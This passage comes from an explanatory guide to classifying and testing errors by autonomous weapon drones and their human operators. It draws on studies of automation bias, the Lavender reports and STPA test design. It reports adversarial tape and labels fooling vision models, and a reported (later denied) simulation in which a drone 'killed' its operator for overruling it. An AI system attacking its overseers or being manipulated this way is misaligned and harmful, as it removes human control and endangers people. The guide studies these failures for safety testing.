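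A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. That explains how autonomy mode could come on, but not why it did. Reuters' *US Navy's Drone Program Could Use Ukrainian Help* (2025) may explain part of this. It cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's own systems and the external autonomy software. Because this account comes from one unnamed source, a coder should record the operator's message as an established cause and the communication fault as a suspected one.

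The coder should record several places where the error occurred, in order. The mistaken message belongs under tasking. Keeping 80 metres away is sensible at sea but impossible for a boat on a tow rope, so applying the rule there was a selection error. If the software had no record of the rope, its world model was also incomplete. There was an execution error because the boat's movements could not produce the separation its software required, even if the engine and steering worked perfectly. The captain could not take over, which was a failure of supervision. This error gets grade 3 because it could have killed him.

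Manson writes that the boat's turn towards the captain remains unexplained. Either a taut rope or a steering command can swing a boat round. Investigators could compare a log of steering commands with the boat's measured heading to determine which it was. After the accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Both changes address the unintended switch to autonomy, but neither would give the software a record of a tow rope.

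In another test weeks later, Reuters reported, one uncrewed boat stalled and another ran into its side while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The moving boat may have failed to detect the stalled one, or detected it and predicted that it would move on. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software ran the boat in the June accident. L3Harris told Manson that the operator who caused that accident did not work for the company. Companies have money at stake in how investigators classify errors, which is another reason to keep the coding independent of them.

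### What causes machine errors

After coders identify the stage at which an error occurred, they still need to find its cause. Unrepresentative training data is a commonly suspected cause of perception errors. Sparrow and colleagues describe a model that has learned what a cat is from pictures of house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly on cougars, even though its software has no bug.

Rare targets make this worse. Suppose developers have 1,000 images without a certain missile launcher and only 40 with one. They can balance the set by using each launcher image 25 times, but the model may learn to recognize the hillside behind the launchers instead of the launchers. Holding back some of the 40 images for testing won't expose the problem if they all show the same hillside. To find out whether the data or the algorithm caused the error, developers can train a different algorithm on the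 old images and the old algorithm on new ones. If only the new images help, the data was probably the cause.

A model can also fail because someone used it outside its operating envelope, the conditions its developers designed and tested it for. If the drone overlooks tanks in snow and its envelope includes snow, the developers probably gave it too few snowy images. If its envelope excludes snow, the cause is the decision to fly it there, and a coder who blames the training data will send the complaint to the developers instead of the people who made that decision.

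A drone whose model works perfectly can still make an error if its data is out of date. For example, a two-hour-old list of friendly positions may leave out a column that has since moved into the search area. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the timestamps on the drone's files with the time of the attack.

Enemy deception can cause errors at different stages. In one experiment described by Popular Science, researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated towards 85. In another, a paper label reading "iPod" made an object-recognition algorithm misidentify an apple. Both were perception errors. False location data from a phone tower, another of the article's examples, would corrupt the machine's measurements at the sensing stage. An evaluator who finds a strange pattern on a vehicle can edit it out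 of the image and run the model again. If the error disappears, the pattern caused it, though intelligence officers may have to establish whether anyone put it there on purpose.

A badly specified goal produces errors even when every part of the machine works as designed. The hull outranked a tank, for example, because somebody told the software to rank targets by recognition score. Software and link faults are harder to pin down because they may come and go. If evaluators replay the same inputs and the drone acts correctly, they should suspect a lost message, a delay or a bug that depends on timing, because a bad map or a badly written goal would normally cause the same error again.

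Suppose the drone flies over a tank and nominates nothing. This could have any of three causes, and an analyst can tell which from the saved image and detections.

| Possible cause | What the saved record contains | Replay that should produce a nomination |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun blinded the camera | A white patch where the tank stood, and no box | A clean image of the same scene |
| The training images included few tanks in snow | A clear image of the tank, with a score of 0.55 | The same tank with the snow removed |
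| The search-area file was out of date | A clear image of the tank, with a score of 0.93, and a note that the software discarded it as outside the area | The same image with the current file |

Errors with the same cause can differ in whether anyone can fix them. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate this with a radar that detects ground targets by their motion. If it misses fast vehicles, it isn't working as designed, and engineers should be able to repair it without making anything else worse. Detecting slow vehicles involves a trade-off because wind also moves things, so a setting that filters out wind-blown objects will also filter out some real targets. Some stationary vehicles may be indistinguishable from their background, and no design with the same sensor will find those. Coders should note which situation they think applies, since a commander who waits for an impossible repair will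 keep losing vehicles.

### Wrong confidence

In 2021, Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program that was right about 25% of the time but "confident" that it was right 90% of the time (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program did well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It did badly when testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down on several missiles. Simpson blamed the training data.

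His account is a good illustration but weak evidence about the cause. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. He also did not give a sample size or explain how the testers measured accuracy. The program was experimental and the test is five years old, so the 25% figure cannot be used to estimate how often a current model would fail when the terrain, weather or camouflage changes.

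Wrong confidence deserves its own label because it can make a poor model dangerous. Suppose two models each make 100 detections and get 25 right. One scores every detection at about 0.25, so the drone's threshold of 0.8 blocks them all. The other scores every detection at 0.90, so all 100 pass, including the 75 that are wrong. The models are equally accurate, but only the overconfident one could cause a wrong engagement. An underconfident model recognises real tanks but scores them too low to pass the threshold.

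A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. In symbols,

P(correct | score = s) = s

so among detections with a score of 0.9, about 90% should be correct. One wrong detection with a score of 0.9 is therefore no proof of wrong confidence, since a well-calibrated model makes that mistake one time in ten. Coders need a batch of detections, and the batch should come from similar conditions. Suppose every detection in a test gets a score of 0.90. In 900 familiar scenes the model is right 97% of the time, and in 100 scenes from a new angle it is right 25% of the time. Overall it gets 898 out of 1,000 right, which makes it look almost perfectly calibrated. An operator flying at the new angle would have no warning that three detections in four were wrong.

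### Coherent failure

Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same moment. They call this coherent failure. For example, a hundred drones with the same software can all make the same mistake.

Suppose that, over a year, 100 human crews and 100 drones each mistake one civilian vehicle in 20 for an armoured vehicle. The crews make their mistakes on different vehicles, because one crew is tired, another is new and a third has the sun in its eyes. The drones all make theirs on milk tankers. When a convoy of milk tankers drives through the search area, the crews misidentify about one in 20 of them, while the drones misidentify every one.

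Human crews can also make the same mistake, because they share training and intelligence. A false report that the enemy is using milk tankers could mislead all of them. Identical drones, meanwhile, can reach different answers because they see a vehicle from different angles and in different light. But crews can disagree about what they see even after the same briefing, and one of them may notice something odd and warn the others. Drones with the same model have much less of this variety unless their designers add it.

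Coherent failure weakens some safeguards. If a second drone with the same software confirms a target, it may be repeating the first drone's error. A drone with a different sensor and a separately trained model is a better check. An enemy who discovers a paint pattern that hides one tank can put it on every tank, and a faulty update can give the whole fleet a new error overnight. But developers who find the fault can correct every drone with one update, which nobody can do with 100 crews.

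Coders should add the software version, the model version and the date of the last update to each event record. Ten attacks on milk tankers by drones running the same version probably have one cause. If coders treat them as ten unrelated accidents, they may miss that all the other drones running that version have the same fault.

### When the stages run together

Not all software has five separate parts. Sparrow and colleagues concede in a footnote that some kinds of AI, like people in many situations, may have no clean division between perception, reasoning and selection. A drone could use a single neural network that turns images into steering commands. Such a network might produce no boxes, labels or ranked options, so a coder who classified an error as "perception" would be guessing.

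The coder should instead enter the range of stages that the network covers, such as "perception to selection, not separable". Evaluators can still test what the network responds to by changing the input. If they replace the tractor in the image with an empty field and the drone no longer dives, the network was responding to the tractor. But they won't know whether it mistook the tractor for a tank or recognised a tractor and steered towards it anyway. Developers who want to know that have to build the network with intermediate outputs that people can read.

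Even when the parts are separate, small errors can add up. Suppose the perception software puts a tank 40 metres too far east and the friendly boundary on the map is 40 metres too far west. If the drone can tolerate either error alone but attacks a friendly tank when they occur together, the coder should record both perception and reasoning errors without choosing a main cause.

### What logs can and cannot recover

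A drone has little room for recording equipment. An uncompressed high-definition colour image takes up about 6 megabytes, so recording 30 a second would fill roughly 220 gigabytes in a 20-minute flight. Ten boxes per image, at 50 bytes each, would take up only 18 megabytes over the same flight. Designers may therefore save all the boxes but only some of the images.

The choice of which images to save affects which errors evaluators can find. If the drone saves images only when it makes a nomination, evaluators will have good evidence about tractors it mistook for tanks but none about tanks it overlooked. Saving a random sample of the other images would help. A drone that explodes destroys its memory, so it has to transmit the important records beforehand. Jamming can prevent that, and can also cut the drone off from its operator, so investigators are most likely to lack a log when the drone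 was acting alone.

A good log can show what the camera recorded, how the model labelled it, which options the software ranked and what commands it sent to the motors, but not what was really on the ground or what was in the training images. Those require a reference standard and the developer's records, respectively. Even a log of every number inside a neural network won't explain a score of 0.85 if nobody can interpret the numbers. Techniques for explaining neural networks can sometimes help, but Sparrow and colleagues note that they require detailed access to the network's structure and weights, which a manufacturer may not want to share.

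Investigators who have the image and the exact version of the model can erase the tractor's tracks in the mud, run the model again and see whether the score falls. If it drops from 0.85 to 0.30, the tracks were an important part of the reason for the error, and the developers know which images to add. This evidence applies only to that scene and others like it. Even with a perfect log of the tractor attack, investigators could not predict how the same model would classify a combine harvester. The Department of Defense warns that when nobody can inspect how an AI component works, its performance is unknown in scenarios that testers have not tried.

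## Classifying errors made with an operator

An operator can stop an attack on a tractor that the recognition model has mistaken for a tank, and can spot a tank that the model has overlooked. But operators also approve false nominations and reject correct ones. Classifying an error requires knowing whether the object was a valid target, whether the machine nominated it and whether the operator attacked it.

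### Eight joint results

These three facts combine in eight ways.

| Object | Machine | Operator | Result | Possible reliance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid target | Nominates it | Attacks | Joint hit | None |
| Valid target | Nominates it | Does not attack | Wrongful rejection | Under-reliance |
| Valid target | Does not nominate it | Attacks | Operator rescue | None |
| Valid target | Does not nominate it | Does not attack | Joint miss | Over-reliance |
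| Not a valid target | Nominates it | Attacks | Joint wrong engagement | Over-reliance |
| Not a valid target | Nominates it | Does not attack | Catch | None |
| Not a valid target | Does not nominate it | Attacks | Operator's own wrong engagement | Under-reliance |
| Not a valid target | Does not nominate it | Does not attack | Joint restraint | None |

What counts as attacking depends on the mode. In approval mode, the operator has to press a button. In supervised mode, letting the countdown run out counts as attacking in this table, even if the operator is watching another drone's video. Operator rescues and the operator's own wrong engagements can occur only if the interface lets operators mark targets by hand. If operators can only answer nominations, every tank the model overlooks ends as a joint miss, even if the operator sees it.

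Psychologists have their own names for reliance errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses "automation bias" for over-reliance. It includes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert appeared. "Algorithm aversion", which is close to under-reliance, means preferring one's own judgement despite having evidence that the machine's is better.

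The table leaves out the target's surroundings. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) imagines a system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but never accounts for nearby civilians. An operator could rightly trust the system to recognize vehicles but wrongly assume that it had also checked for bystanders. If it then hit a tank parked beside a school bus, the three facts would still make the strike a joint hit, even though the operator had relied on a check that the system never made.

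### Telling over-reliance from an honest mistake

A joint wrong engagement is weak evidence of over-reliance, because the operator might have made the same mistake alone. For example, an operator might mistake a tractor under a tarpaulin, with a long pipe on its trailer, for a weapon. If the operator would have attacked it without a nomination, the error was misidentification, and more scepticism about the model would not have helped. Good results are just as hard to interpret. An operator who approves every nomination unread will produce joint hits as long as the model is right, and one who rejects every nomination will make catches as well as wrongful rejections.

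Experts can disagree about whether a crew relied on a system too much or too little, even in a famous case. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use it as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Puscas uses it as an example of over-trust. She writes that a badly designed display led to the airliner being identified as a fighter and made it seem to be descending towards the ship, and that the crew didn't challenge the identification because they were overconfident in Aegis.

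According to the first account, this was the operator's own wrong engagement, but according to Puscas it was a joint one. Both could be partly right if the computer held correct data but the screens presented it badly. In that case, "display" belongs in the form's place field, and neither reliance label can be assigned with confidence without a record of what the crew saw.

Replaying the event with other operators provides better evidence if only half of them see the nomination. Suppose 20 operators see the unmarked tractor image, and 3 attack. Another 20 see it with the drone's box and score, and 12 attack. The nomination raised the share of wrong attacks from 15% to 60%, so about nine of the 12 probably attacked because of it. Those nine can't be identified, so coders could enter over-reliance as a well-supported suspected cause for the original operator, but not as an established one.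 The same replay with a real tank that the model missed would test whether the missing box made operators overlook the tank.

Commentators often skip this step. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship appears to be a textbook case of automation bias, but acknowledges that no outsider knows how the analyst used AI.

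### Errors the table cannot show

The table does not distinguish nominations that arrive too late or are unreadable from other nominations. Suppose the drone correctly marks a tank, but the operator's screen shows only a grey smudge and the code "AFV-3 0.84". The operator can't make sense of it and does nothing. This looks like a wrongful rejection, although the operator never rejected anything. Training operators to trust the machine would not prevent this error, because the fault is in the display.

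Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the machine is in. An operator who thinks the drone needs approval may leave a false nomination on the screen while checking a map. If the drone is in supervised mode, it attacks ten seconds later. An operator with the opposite belief waits for the drone to attack a tank while the drone waits for permission, and the tank drives away. In both cases, the operator may have judged the object correctly. During a trial, evaluators can pause the exercise and ask the operator which mode the drone is in. After combat, they can compare the mode log with the operator's commands and radio messages.

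Puscas reports proposals for interfaces that show the current mode and the limits of the automation, and that help people through changes of mode. These changes may become more frequent. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) argue in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* that the level of automation should adapt to the situation, with more automatic engagement when time is very short. That may be necessary against incoming missiles, but the mode would then change at the busiest moments, when an operator is most likely to miss it.

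A handover fails when control passes to someone who isn't ready for it. Suppose the drone is diving at a vehicle when its recognition score drops to 0.4, and it returns control with three seconds left. The operator has to find the vehicle, work out why the drone returned control, and steer. Puscas describes what researchers call the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to have the information needed to take over. Operators' skills also fade when a machine works well for a long time. Coders should record when the alarm appeared, what information it gave, and when the operator gave the first useful command. A replay can show whether anyone could have taken over in time.

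Operators can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around the machine. In the standard account that Puscas sets out, a person has to perceive what is there, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. An operator may overlook a column of trucks at the edge of the map, see it without realising that it is friendly, or know that it is friendly without foreseeing that it will enter the search area in four minutes. A brighter icon would help an operator who overlooked the column, but not one who misjudged its speed.

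An operator's awareness fades when little happens. Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect a supervisor to be constantly vigilant, and cites a British defence ministry report that suggests asking operators to search for particular objects or explore anomalies. Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, told her that the tasks have to be meaningful. Having operators press a button every five minutes to confirm they are awake might prove that they are present, but not that they know where the trucks are.

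An operator may also have too many drones to supervise. Suppose each drone gives a ten-second countdown before attacking, and the operator needs six seconds to check a nomination and cancel if necessary. If two countdowns start together, the operator finishes the second check after 12 seconds, two seconds after that drone has attacked. The operator's average workload could still look light if there were long gaps between most nominations. Coders should therefore record how many countdowns were running at the time, as well as how many drones the operator had.

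Some operators cannot check a nomination. If the drone sends the label "tank" without a picture, an operator who approves it is relying entirely on the machine. Approving a wrong label counts as over-reliance, but the operator could have avoided the error only by refusing every nomination. The cause is the missing evidence, which the people who designed the screen or wrote the procedure can supply.

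### Tracing errors through paired loops

Coders need a way to find these errors systematically, preferably before anyone builds the system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer one. It builds on diagrams by LaMonica and colleagues in which the person and the machine each run their own observe-orient-decide-act loop, often at very different speeds. The method has five steps:

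1. Draw both loops side by side, with each activity in the lane of whoever performs it.
2. Mark every point of interaction, where one side passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each interaction.
4. Rewrite those failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

In the third step, analysts examine the interaction through what Larwood and colleagues call lenses. One lens is human intent, which they use to compare what the user does with what the designer intended. With the armoured-vehicle drone, an operator who examines the picture before deciding is using the nomination as intended. Approving a nomination without examining the picture because the score is high would be misuse, and muting nominations because they are annoying would be disuse. Abuse could mean deliberately setting the drone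 to hunt vehicles it is forbidden to attack.

The other lens is a set of six questions about machine behaviour. The table applies them to one interaction, in which the drone decides to nominate an object and the operator observes the nomination on a screen.

| Property | Question | Possible failure on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | It nominates a tractor |
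| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Most false nominations are farm machinery |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Replaying one image produces different scores |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input greatly change the output? | A slight turn lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.79, and the nomination disappears |
| Uncertainty | Does the system take account of confidence and report it? | The screen shows a label but no score |
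| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the operating envelope? | Recognition collapses as light snow becomes heavy |

In the stability failure, the score moves back and forth across the 0.8 threshold as the drone circles a real tank, so the box on the operator's screen flickers. Tracing backwards, the analyst finds two causes. The camera angle changes constantly, and the software uses a single threshold for showing and removing a nomination. Tracing forwards, the analyst finds two ways the operator might respond. The operator might decide that the drone is guessing and ignore it, which would be disuse and could end in a wrongful rejection. Or the operator might start approving nominations quickly, before they vanish, which would be misuse and could end in the approval of a tractor as a target.

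One cause can therefore produce both under-reliance and over-reliance. A common remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching on and off. The nomination could appear at 0.80 and remain until the score fell below 0.70. This would stop the flicker, but a tractor whose score briefly reached 0.80 would also stay on the screen longer. Evaluators would therefore have to test the remedy with tractors as well as tanks.

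Larwood and colleagues take their worked example from air traffic control. They describe a hypothetical AI system that recommends a landing order, inspired by a 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it declared a fuel emergency. The controller in the example cannot understand the system's recommendation. Possible causes include unfamiliar data or an order that keeps changing. The controller may learn to ignore the system or may follow it without understanding.

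The method is good for finding places where a team might fail, but it doesn't estimate how often the team will fail. The invented case can't show whether analysts would find more errors this way than with an ordinary safety review. Larwood and colleagues also leave analysts to devise their own way of tracing failures, so two teams could start from the same diagram and reach different conclusions. The intent lens compares the user with the designer, so it can miss a commander who orders both to cut corners.

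### Experiments on reliance

To measure how often people rely on AI too much or too little, researchers have to control the advice people get. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice pictures with feedback, they had ten test rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden.

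In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. In the control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the rate estimated with a statistical model was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as distrust among complete novices, excess trust among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. People changed their answer more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was described as "extensively tested",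 but more often for the AI when the description was "still in testing".

The curve is evidence about reliance but not direct evidence about over-reliance, because it combines sensible changes of mind with foolish ones. During practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, or 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the average participant had good reason to take advice. The 16% is also less certain than it looks, because few participants had scores near the top of the index of AI background. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, while the index reached 0.9.

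Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
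| Trials in the main comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice when given it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The third and fourth rows are percentages of all the trials in the comparison. The last row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, among other things. By both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the matched public sample changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

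Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of recognizing the aircraft in the pictures, but people's willingness to accept advice from an AI could still have changed in three years.

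The 44% in the fourth row may not show that distrust is far more common than excess trust, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way. They caution that people may keep an answer because they feel sure of it, not because they distrust the AI. The number of trials raises a more serious doubt. Kahn and colleagues describe an analysis of cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. Advice that is right or wrong at random should contradict the first answer in about half of these, or 262. The reported 516 is much closer to the total of 524, and the public's 1,592 is likewise close to an expected total of 1,560.

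The 44% therefore probably includes cadets who had no reason to change their first answer, because it was right and the advice agreed with it. If so, it can't be used as a rate of wrongful rejection. The finding about wrong advice is sounder, because a person can switch to a wrong answer only if the advice contradicted a right one.

Attitudes provide clearer evidence of distrust. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by a margin of 6.9 percentage points. In the public sample, more people agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. But a person's opinion of AI in general is a poor guide to how they will use a particular drone after working with it for six months.

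Experience with a good system could make over-reliance worse than these surveys suggest. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. The survey participants saw only ten pictures and had no record of the system's past performance. A drone operator might see 200 correct nominations before the system wrongly nominates a tractor. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, because no participant had to notice an aircraft that the AI had failed to flag. A better test would use serving operators, run for weeks, and include both rare false nominations and targets that the machine misses. It would also measure the catch rate, the share of false nominations that operators reject.

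### The Lavender reports

The best-known allegation of approval without proper checks concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that Bo uses as her example. Yuval Abraham reported it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. According to Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the Gaza war to adopt Lavender's lists of people to kill, without having to examine why the machine had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. The source who spent about 20 seconds checking each target's sex said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". According to the article, Lavender erred in about 10% of cases and occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

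The 10% seems to come from an internal check. Ynetnews, also citing unnamed sources, reported that an intelligence unit examined a random sample and concluded that Lavender was 90% accurate, and that the military then approved its extensive use. UPI (2024) repeated the Guardian's figure of 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. If 10% of those were errors, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This estimate is uncertain because the accounts do not establish the sample's size or what the checkers counted as an error. It also covers nominations, not deaths. The number of wrong engagements would depend on how many marked people the military attacked and how many false nominations officers caught. Checking the target's sex would not catch a civilian man.

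Most of this comes from anonymous sources. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement, according to Common Dreams. The claims about rubber-stamping, the 20 seconds and the error rate all depend on such accounts. +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the newspaper's report does not independently confirm them.

*Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (AI Incident Database, 2024) contains the Israeli military's full reply. The military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian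 harm of each strike.

The military's and the officers' accounts of Lavender may be compatible, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post report from December 2024, think that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by Israel in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which would be a problem however long the analysts took. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems. Logs of approval times, rejections and the intelligence that analysts opened would settle much of the dispute.

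If the officers' account is accurate, an attack on a wrongly marked man was a joint wrong engagement, and the approval was over-reliance. But a coder who recorded only this would blame the wrong level of command. Kahn and colleagues argue that when procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is senior decisions, not an individual's bias. The coder should therefore enter the order that let officers skip reviewing the intelligence in the cause field. Teaching officers to be more sceptical would achieve little if they still had 20 seconds per name and no duty to look at the evidence.

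## Designing tests that expose each kind of error

Before a military uses a system in war, testers can collect the kind of logs missing from the Lavender dispute and provoke errors while nobody is in danger. If a test produces no errors, the testers may have chosen easy conditions.

In June 2023 the Guardian reported that a US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation because the operator kept overruling it. The colonel who had told the story then said it was a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Wood (2023) points out in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that finding this behaviour in a simulation would have been a good result, because tests exist to find such problems before deployment. He also warns that developers will hide setbacks if every one brings calls to cancel the project.

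A test that looks for errors has six steps:

1. Work out which actions by the drone or its operator would be dangerous.
2. Turn those actions into scenarios.
3. Choose the modes in which to run each scenario.
4. Plant errors that would otherwise be too rare to study.
5. Record what the machine and the operator did.
6. Stop according to a rule set before the first run.

### Deriving the dangerous actions

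For the first step, testers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook*. It treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen when a person or a computer gives the wrong command, even if every component works.

Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the armoured-vehicle drone, one loss is the death of a farmer, and the hazard is an armed drone diving at something that is not a valid target. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The commander sets the mode and the search area, the operator approves or cancels, and the software steers the drone and fires the warhead. The drone sends back video, nominations and warnings.

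Next, the analysts check each command in the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) describes each unsafe control action in four parts: the controller, the type, the command and the context.

| Type | Controller | Command | Context that makes it dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Operator | Cancel | A countdown is running on a tractor |
| Given when harmful | Operator | Approve | The nominated tank belongs to a friendly battalion |
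| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Drone software | Arm the warhead | The drone is still beside its launch crew |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Drone software | Dive | The tank has driven in among civilian cars |

The last column is the most useful to testers, because it describes the conditions they have to create on the range.

The Mars Polar Lander is a real example of a command that stopped too soon. According to INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, the lander's software cut the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Sensors on the landing legs had produced false signals as the legs unfolded, and the software treated them as a landing. No component had failed. The sensors were known to produce this noise, but the software requirements left it out, so testing each part against its specification could have missed the problem.

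The Department of Defense reports a 2023 case study in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some procedures for passing control between the person and the machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe was possibly unsafe. The Department does not compare STPA with another kind of second review, which might have found many of the same issues.

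STPA doesn't estimate probabilities. It can show that an operator might fail to cancel an attack on a tractor, but not whether this will happen once in ten countdowns or once in ten thousand. The number of unsafe actions it lists isn't a reliable measure of risk either, because results vary widely with the analysts' expertise, so a drone with 50 entries may be safer than one with 20. Testers can use the severity grades from the coding form to decide which actions to test first, but they need to run the tests to find out how often each one occurs.

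### Turning actions into scenarios

The final part of STPA asks why each unsafe action might happen. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, maps the places where control can break down. Four of them could explain why a countdown on a tractor runs out:

- **A wrong picture of the situation.** The operator thinks the drone is in approval mode and will wait.
- **Late feedback.** The video lags by four seconds, so the operator sees the countdown with only six seconds left.
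- **A lost command.** The operator cancels in time, but jamming blocks the message.
- **Conflicting commands.** The operator cancels, and a second operator who hasn't noticed restarts the attack.

Each of the four explanations needs its own scenario, because all four would look the same in a list of wrong engagements. They also need different fixes, since retraining the operator, for instance, would not prevent the lost command.

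Analysts can also build scenarios from a table of conditions. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) describes context tables, which list combinations of the facts a controller has to know before acting. With three modes, three states of the radio link (clear, delayed and lost) and four kinds of object (enemy tank, friendly tank, tractor and decoy), the drone's table has 36 rows. For each row, the analysts decide whether diving would be dangerous and whether failing to dive would be. This is tedious, but it makes them consider cases they would otherwise miss, such as a friendly tank that appears in supervised mode just after the link fails.

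Thomas (2023) advises starting with a few broad scenarios and looking for a design change before working out the details. For example, if engineers make the drone abandon every countdown when it loses its link, testers no longer need to study what operators do in that situation. They do need to test whether the drone detects every loss of the link, including when the video freezes but the radio still shows a connection.

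A finished scenario includes the correct action as well as the conditions. For example, the conditions might be supervised mode, a tractor on a farm track at dusk, a score of 0.85 and two other countdowns running, and the correct action would be to cancel within ten seconds.

### What to test in each mode

For approval mode, the Department of Defense wants testers to focus on the interface and whether it lets people make informed decisions. A correct approval doesn't prove that the decision was informed, so after some approvals testers can blank the screen and ask whether the vehicle had wheels or tracks, and what was parked next to it. An operator who approved a real tank but can't answer was relying on the AI's label.

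In supervised mode, testers should measure separately how often the machine detects a problem and alerts the operator, and how often the operator then responds effectively. Suppose a drone starts 40 dives at objects that are not valid targets. The software raises an alert in 30 of them, and operators cancel 24 of those in time. They cancel none of the ten dives without an alert, so 16 attacks go ahead. Faster responses to alerts could have prevented at most six of these attacks. Preventing the other ten would have required better detection or an operator who noticed the problem unaided.

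Tests of autonomous mode should check whether the machine acts reliably within the commander's intent when nobody can correct it. Intent is often narrower than the order. A commander who sends a drone to destroy armoured vehicles near a bridge may want to stop a column from crossing. If the column has surrendered and its crews are standing beside their tanks, an attack would match the target description but not the intent, and would also be unlawful. Testers should include scenarios like this, in which the recognition model identifies the target correctly but the machine should not attack.

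Testing in approval and supervised modes often requires a simulator or another controlled setting, according to the Department, while testing in autonomous mode may require more realistic and changeable surroundings. Testers who fly a drone in autonomous mode can fit it with runtime assurance, a simple monitoring program that takes over if the drone breaks a safety limit. The monitor lets them try dangerous situations, but it also hides errors. If the monitor stops a dive at a tractor and the fielded drone will not carry the monitor, testers should count the dive as a wrong engagement.

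### Boundaries, failure paths and adversaries

STPA relies on people to imagine what might go wrong. Three other techniques can find failures that the analysts overlooked.

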